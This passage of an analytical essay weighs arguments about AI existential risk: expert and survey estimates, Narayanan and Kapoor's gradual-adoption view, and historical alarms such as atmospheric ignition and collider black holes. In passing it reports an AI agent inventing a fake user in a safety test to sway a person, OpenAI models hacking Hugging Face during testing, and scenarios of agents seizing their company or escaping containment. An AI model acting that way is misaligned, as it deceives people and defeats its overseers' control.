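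Sceptics also object to the length of the argument, since it fails if any one step fails. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would have a 6 percent chance. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI in the wrong hands is already dangerous, but that is a different danger. A better answer is that the steps support one another. If nobody can tell what a system is aiming at, for example, it is also harder to learn from its failures. Still, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 95 percent, which this argument supports only if each step is about 99 percent certain. The evidence for the second and third steps is good enough to make the conclusion a serious possibility, but far too weak to justify that much certainty.

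### Comparison with looms, trains and telephones

People also thought the train was unlike anything before it, so it is worth checking whether the differences cited by researchers worried about superintelligence are new.

People who hold this view say that AI can pursue goals. Some older machines could also do this in a limited way. James Watt's governor adjusted a valve to keep a steam engine at a steady speed, and in 1943 the US Navy used torpedoes that steered toward the sound of a submarine, but neither device could choose how to reach its goal. An AI agent can work out intermediate steps that nobody specified. Christiano's example is a Claude agent that invented a fake user in a safety test to win over a person who stood in its way.

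They also say that AI can help to improve its successors. Butler noticed machinery helping to make machinery in 1863, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. In those cases people supplied most of the ideas, so progress was limited by how fast people could think. Good's runaway improvement requires the machine to do the inventing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. If the companies are right, this is the most important difference, because no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself.

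The view that superintelligence is unlike earlier machines does not by itself imply disaster. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, contrasts Vinge, who wrote of the "physical extinction of the human race", with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also foresaw enormously faster progress but was much more confident that people could control it.

Finally, AI frightens many of its own builders. Marks writes that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The makers of looms and telephones did not talk about their products like this. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb did, and so did the biologists who called for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. The bomb was as dangerous as its builders feared, but gene splicing has so far been much safer than some of the biologists thought it might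 be. The builders' fear is a good reason to compare AI with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering instead of bicycles, but it doesn't show which of those two technologies AI will resemble.

No earlier machine had all these features together. This weakens the sceptics' appeal to history, since the harmlessness of looms is little evidence about a machine so different from them. It also means that people who are concerned about superintelligence have no historical record to support their own case.

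### What Hubinger and Christiano predict

Without a record, people fall back on the judgment of experts. Two recent estimates have had wide attention, and they are about different things.

Hubinger's figure is for AI killing all humans. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about systems that may soon develop and improve themselves. Nolan adds that, by Hubinger's account, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate".

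The "high risk" Christiano described in Toronto was of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, which is not the same as extinction. A week later he put the risk of a takeover in the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

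*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates from other researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated | Above 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
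| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | None stated; "significantly more" if developers race ahead without precautions | About 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction | Next three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Christiano's two figures are compatible if the risk grows over time. A 10 percent risk in the first year, followed by about 25 percent in each of the next two years, would bring the total to roughly 50 percent. He said that much of the risk comes later.

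Christiano's views have changed a great deal. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of advanced AI at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. He now sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. One of his reasons is the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but one that has moved this far could move again. Hinton has also had to revise a forecast. He predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now admits that he was off by about a factor of three.

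### What AI researchers say in surveys

People who make headlines may not be typical, so surveys are a useful check. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 people, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across differently worded questions, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

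These answers depend heavily on the wording. In the group's 2022 survey, the typical answer was 5 percent for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 percent when the question mentioned people losing control of AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction.

The sample may also be skewed. About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

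A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most (RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 percent put existential risk first. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent said AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent said the reverse. Tech Brew also notes that the team did its fieldwork in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about something already happening, such as fraud.

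Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. However, someone could hold that policy view whether they think extinction is likely or unlikely.

Before a Harvard event on the subject, the median estimate among the audience, who had chosen to attend, was 40 to 60 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the researchers' question. Since the models learned from what people have written, their answer is not independent evidence.

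### What a 10 percent estimate can establish

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls an estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction "a hunch with a percent sign." Nobody has data on such extinctions, and averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. In a 2022 exercise with 169 experts and forecasters, answers ranged from 0 to about 75 percent in nearly every group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01 percent (LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Yampolskiy). Both men are experienced computer scientists, but at most one of them can be close to right.

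Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when a scientist says "10%", the public assumes the figure is based on measurements. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly says that people inside an AI company can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Gold would prefer researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. But "a serious risk" could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand, and readers deciding what to do about it need to know which the speaker means.

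The estimates show that many people who build AI think it could be catastrophic, and that the field has no consensus that the risk is negligible, but they can't establish that the true risk is 10 percent rather than 1 or 30.

Some decisions don't require that precision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and LeCun's 0.01 percent still means 800,000. This kind of calculation is weak on its own, because anyone can invent a disaster, give it a small probability and demand action. The 1 percent therefore needs support beyond the number of people who believe it, and for superintelligence most of that support has to come from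 the four steps.

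## The view that AI will change society gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, start from how earlier technologies came into everyday use, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares start from what a superintelligence could do once it existed. *AI as Normal Technology*, the long essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word "normal" led some readers to think they were dismissing AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

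### Why a new ability takes years to matter

Their main claim is that a new AI ability changes society only after several further steps, each at its own speed. Narayanan listed these steps in slides for a World Bank conference, with an example of each and a way to measure it.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
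| Innovation | Companies build products with it | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Habits, organizations and laws change | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators |

Invention can be very fast. The program AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades. A car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time. Progress can be slow even where safety isn't at stake, because organizations leave much of what they know unwritten, and an AI system can't learn it by reading.

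Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who switched to it saved little. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training. The IMF (2025) describes a similar delay with steam power, which brought its gains only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

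Software spreads more easily than wiring, since a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. The two authors reply that access is not the same as use. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. The 2025 guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day.

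That last example also counts against the gradual view. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. One product update removed much of a barrier to using them that had lasted nearly a year.

### A hospital tool that missed two thirds of cases

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Their cautionary example is a tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the medical records software company that makes the tool, described its predictions as 76 to 83 percent accurate. Researchers at the University of Michigan then examined the records of 38,455 patients at their own hospital, of whom 2,552 had sepsis. The tool flagged only 843 of those (Mind Matters, 2021), and 88 percent of its alerts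 were for patients without sepsis.

A later study helps explain the failure. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Doctors order tests for patients they are already worried about, so the tool may have been detecting the doctors' suspicions instead of the disease. Epic objected that the researchers in the original study had not adjusted the tool to their hospital's patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

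The case is good evidence that a system can do well in its maker's tests and badly in a hospital. But it does little to support the claim that caution slows adoption, because many hospitals were using the tool before anyone independent had properly checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. Hospitals gave this tool an important job without such proof, although doctors still decided how to respond to each alert.

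### What happened when programmers adopted AI

If AI spreads quickly anywhere, it should be in software, where users are technically skilled and the tools work best. Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI coding help had increased programmers' output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limit. The study measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025. That average did not double until April 2026, ten months after the goal was set, when it reached 44.3.

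The researchers can confidently attribute only part of this to AI. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by about 46 percent by April 2026. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, which might be due to chance, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

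Checking the code then became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, which is reassuring, but that is a crude measure of quality.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged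 versions of a program. In four app marketplaces, the study found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

The researchers explain this with a "weak link" model, in which people must still review, combine and release whatever AI writes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version, suppose that code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally at some step and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³) raised to the power −⅓. Doubling the code alone raises output by about 21 percent, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only about 26 percent.

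Both studies support the claim that AI's effects lag behind its abilities, but they give less support to the claim that the effects will take decades. The 26 percent ceiling holds only while people have to do the next step, and the company that He and colleagues studied got around its shortage of reviewers by letting AI do much of the reviewing. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that companies would keep humans in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But when checking became a bottleneck, this company let humans check a smaller share of its code. However, He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favorable case, and even there they found no clear gain in code projects begun before 2022.

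### How the view changed in 2026

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI would gradually take on more of the work of AI research and that a sudden moment of self-improvement was unlikely. In a guide published later that year, they argued that even an AI that improved its own design could not remove external obstacles such as slow institutions, so they had seen little reason to discuss self-improvement. In a footnote, they granted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it.

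By November 2026, AI that automates AI research had moved to the top of their research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization, STABL, and the first question on its list is how to measure progress toward such AI. They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also want serious reform of institutions, and criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They still hold that human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI changes society. Their emphasis has changed more than their thesis, since the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity, but they now want early warning of automated AI research, which they had once hardly discussed.

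They are not convinced that automated research is close. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes a test they describe in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work. According to R&D World (2026), the agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

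The test covered only two papers, and AI companies have released stronger models since. It shows that those agents could not do original research well in mid-2026, but it can't show how long this will remain true. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is the right way to find out.

Kapoor and colleagues chart the rival views by how seriously people take AI's power and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics expect this too, and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology itself. People who want to protect existing institutions from AI take the obstacles seriously but not the technology, while Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously.

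Like the sceptics who compare AI with past panics, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to history and doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. But Mueller uses history to count failed predictions of doom, while they use it to estimate how fast a technology spreads, so their argument doesn't depend on past fears having been foolish. They expect AI to do real damage, as the Industrial Revolution did through harsh working conditions and exploitation. They also expect rapid technical progress, as people worried about superintelligence do, and by late 2025 they were working with the *AI 2027* team on a statement of shared views.

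### Harm before anyone adopts the system

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that AI's risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The main objection is that an AI system could be dangerous before society adopts it. Electricity could do little until factory owners rebuilt their factories, but a system that breaks out of a laboratory's computers could do harm without having any customers. In Christiano's scenario, the agents begin by taking control of the company that made them. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came nowhere near a takeover, but they were in internal testing at the time.

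AI companies have the fewest reasons to delay using new models. A hospital must protect patients and satisfy regulators before it changes how it works, while an AI company can use a new model for AI research immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to delay AI self-improvement, if it comes.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, concedes that human attackers don't have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labor market slowly but thinks its dangers justify limits on what companies can release. The argument from electrification is therefore about the economy, and the case for safety needs separate support. The 2025 guide similarly notes that a reader can consistently accept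 one and reject the other.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change is that AI can't be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. They predict, for example, that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect an AI system's bad aims to show up early. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard a system that hides its aims as an engineering problem, because developers can examine its internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

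The rest is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening the computer security of critical infrastructure, screening purchases of materials for biological weapons, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models in few hands. Limits on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The 2026 essay argues that AI has no such bottleneck and that rival countries can match the best models within months. Restrictions would also deny defenders the tools they need to find weaknesses before attackers do.

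This is a good answer to the danger from human attackers. If a restricted ability will spread within months anyway, society has to be able to withstand it. A delay of months still helps, and the essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

The gradual view is a much weaker answer to a rogue system inside a laboratory, which might be more capable than anything the defenders outside have. The paperclip example covers a clumsy machine, but not one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape. People also can't count on help from other AI systems if the same training methods have given those systems bad aims. Slow diffusion does offer some protection, because a rogue system has less to seize in a world with few robots and automated factories.

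Limits on public release would not solve this problem either, since the system is already running inside the company. Strict containment and monitoring within the laboratory would address it directly. Narayanan and Kapoor support monitoring AI systems and restricting what they can access. Their proposals for transparency and whistleblower protection would help outsiders learn whether a company was taking these steps.

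Some of their other advice could make matters worse if they are wrong about superintelligence. They favor wide access to powerful AI, including open-source models, so that no company or government gains too much control. They acknowledge that wide access could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Until research settles this, the case for wide access depends on their claim that people with AI tools can keep up with any AI system.

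## How six earlier alarms were settled

Narayanan and Kapoor think research could settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger. Scientists and engineers have had to settle such questions before. In six well-documented cases, someone described how a new technology could do enormous harm before it had done any. One fear came true. The other five ended in different ways, not all of them reassuring.

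### The nuclear chain reaction

Scientists worried about atomic explosions before they knew that atoms had nuclei. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator. *Nuclear Fission*, a history of reactions to the discovery of fission (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), reports that the physicist Ernest Rutherford joked the same year that a wave of atomic disintegration might turn the whole globe into helium.

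Rutherford later told a friend that he slept soundly, because if such a disaster were possible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". By 1933 he also had experimental reasons to doubt that anyone could get useful energy from atoms. Two researchers in his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, an enormous amount for one atom. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target, so the machine used far more energy than the splits released.

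In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. Newspapers tended to drop that condition. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way around the problem. Protons rarely hit a nucleus because both have a positive charge and repel each other. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron would produce two, two would produce four, and so on. After 81 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

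Szilard did not know which element would do this. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium, but beryllium doesn't work. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Much of the patent relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and a sensible reader in 1934 could have dismissed it. Badash and colleagues report that Einstein thought atomic energy a vain hope that year, and that Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

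In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks physicists realized that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard now had the element he had been looking for, but his colleagues still doubted that it would sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, responded "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10 percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another supplement to their book.

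Szilard persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939, which eventually led to the Manhattan Project, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*. The first chain reaction ran on December 2, 1942, a little over nine years after Szilard's idea (the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* gives both dates). Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

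Rutherford's two reassurances failed because neither covered Szilard's idea. The low hit rate applied to protons, and Szilard proposed using neutrons. The age of the planet was good evidence that the Earth would not catch fire by itself, but refined uranium assembled into bombs does not occur naturally.

### Ignition of the atmosphere

In 1942, while physicists were still working out how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that it might accidentally destroy the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes his concern that a fission explosion might heat the air enough to make its nuclei fuse, and that the fusion would release more heat and spread. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, checked Teller's calculation and found unjustified assumptions in it. He later said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute",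 according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Teller and two other physicists, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a report that stayed classified until 1973. They dated it August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may not match the wartime calculations in every detail.

A nuclear fire spreads through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The energy would come mainly from pairs of nitrogen nuclei fusing. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei in the hot gas. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the fire goes out if this ratio stays above 1.

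Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts, the most any likely reaction would yield. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, about 1.6, at just above 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb.

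The factor of 1.6, though small, applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce. According to the report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching such temperatures would take bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, far larger than any under consideration. In a fireball that large, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and take still more energy from them.

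The physicists still recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The public was worried too, especially about bombs exploding under water, and Bethe (1946) responded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calling the concern "very well taken". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that the oceans could ignite only if the water held about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. Ignition would also take a bomb of 20 million megatons, while the largest ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

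This is the best example of calculation settling an alarm. The physicists had a well-tested theory, could list the reactions that mattered, and could make the more dangerous assumption at each step.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that issued the 1946 report, later got a similar calculation badly wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the bomb's designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had left the reactions of one, lithium-7, out of their model. Those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

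Castle Bravo shows that experts can fail even when they understand the physics and know the stakes are high, because they can calculate every reaction on their list correctly but leave one off. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the rate of nitrogen fusion, which gives no protection against omitting a reaction. They knew this, and allowed that the air might burn in a less simple way they had not considered.

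### Particle colliders

A particle collider smashes atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN in Geneva, critics feared three disasters. A collision might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or it might shift empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

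These events depend on physics that nobody has tested, so a calculation like Teller's would have been weak evidence. Physicists relied mainly on observations of nature instead. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the number of collisions at CERN's LHC with the number cosmic rays produce naturally. More than 30 billion trillion cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 100 million billion collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

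Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target on Earth, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at high speed and may pass through the planet. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth in either case, but a neutral one might not.

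The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers still see old ones. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, black holes would grow too slowly for this test to work, but they would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

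Johnson (2009) argues in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal history of the dispute, that CERN presented this case with more confidence than it deserved. CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate. By 2008 some physicists had questioned that theory, and CERN switched to an argument based on cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano's argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs, but CERN's review drew on astronomical bodies much more broadly, and CERN's science policy committee called the result "proof". Mangano also co-wrote the review, so it was hardly an independent check on his work.

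Confident assurances had failed before. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek had given theoretical reasons why colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined those reasons.

The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only survivors can compile a record of disasters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if disasters usually destroyed planets within 10,000 years, observers on the few surviving planets would find no such disaster in their past. They tried to avoid this problem by using the Earth's formation date. They reasoned that if disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Because the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the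 Big Bang, they concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their argument contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first 4 billion years as one that formed early. We therefore can't infer anything about how common disasters are from the Earth's formation date.

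The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without harm, and searches there have found no microscopic black holes. The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence than the Earth's survival, because people could have seen distant stars explode and survived. The alarm about black holes is about as settled as it could be.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The errors in the collider debate led Ord and colleagues to a general point about very small risks. When experts report that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they are really giving the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Readers also have to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

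P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument holds times the chance that it holds, plus the risk if it fails times the chance that it fails.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such reports contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

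| Risk according to the report | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion, by two independent arguments | 1 in a million that both are flawed | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 10 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 10 percent |

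The figure in the second row comes from a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In the table, a number that small is no more reassuring than one in a billion, because the chance of a mistake is far larger than either. A second argument does help if it would still hold when the first failed, which is why Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering three.

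A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all checked as closely as the top journals do. One safety argument for RHIC needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths in return for the knowledge gained, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the total risk of a disaster that killed everyone had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of such a disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They could see no good basis for assuming that, and they thought CERN's report should not settle the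 question.

That last probability is the most disputable part of the formula, since nobody can measure it. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. Lord Kelvin miscalculated the Earth's age because he knew nothing of radioactivity, but nothing terrible followed. A destructive black hole would require several unlikely things to be true at once, and a physicist could reasonably put the risk far below 0.15 percent even if CERN's review was worthless. Ord and colleagues would answer that the physicist should write down the reasons for that estimate so others can check them. The formula is more useful for finding missing arguments than for estimating the risk.

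It also doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but nobody has suggested how it might. Not dropping it could just as easily be fatal, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. But someone has described how a collider or a hydrogen bomb might end the world.

### Recombinant DNA

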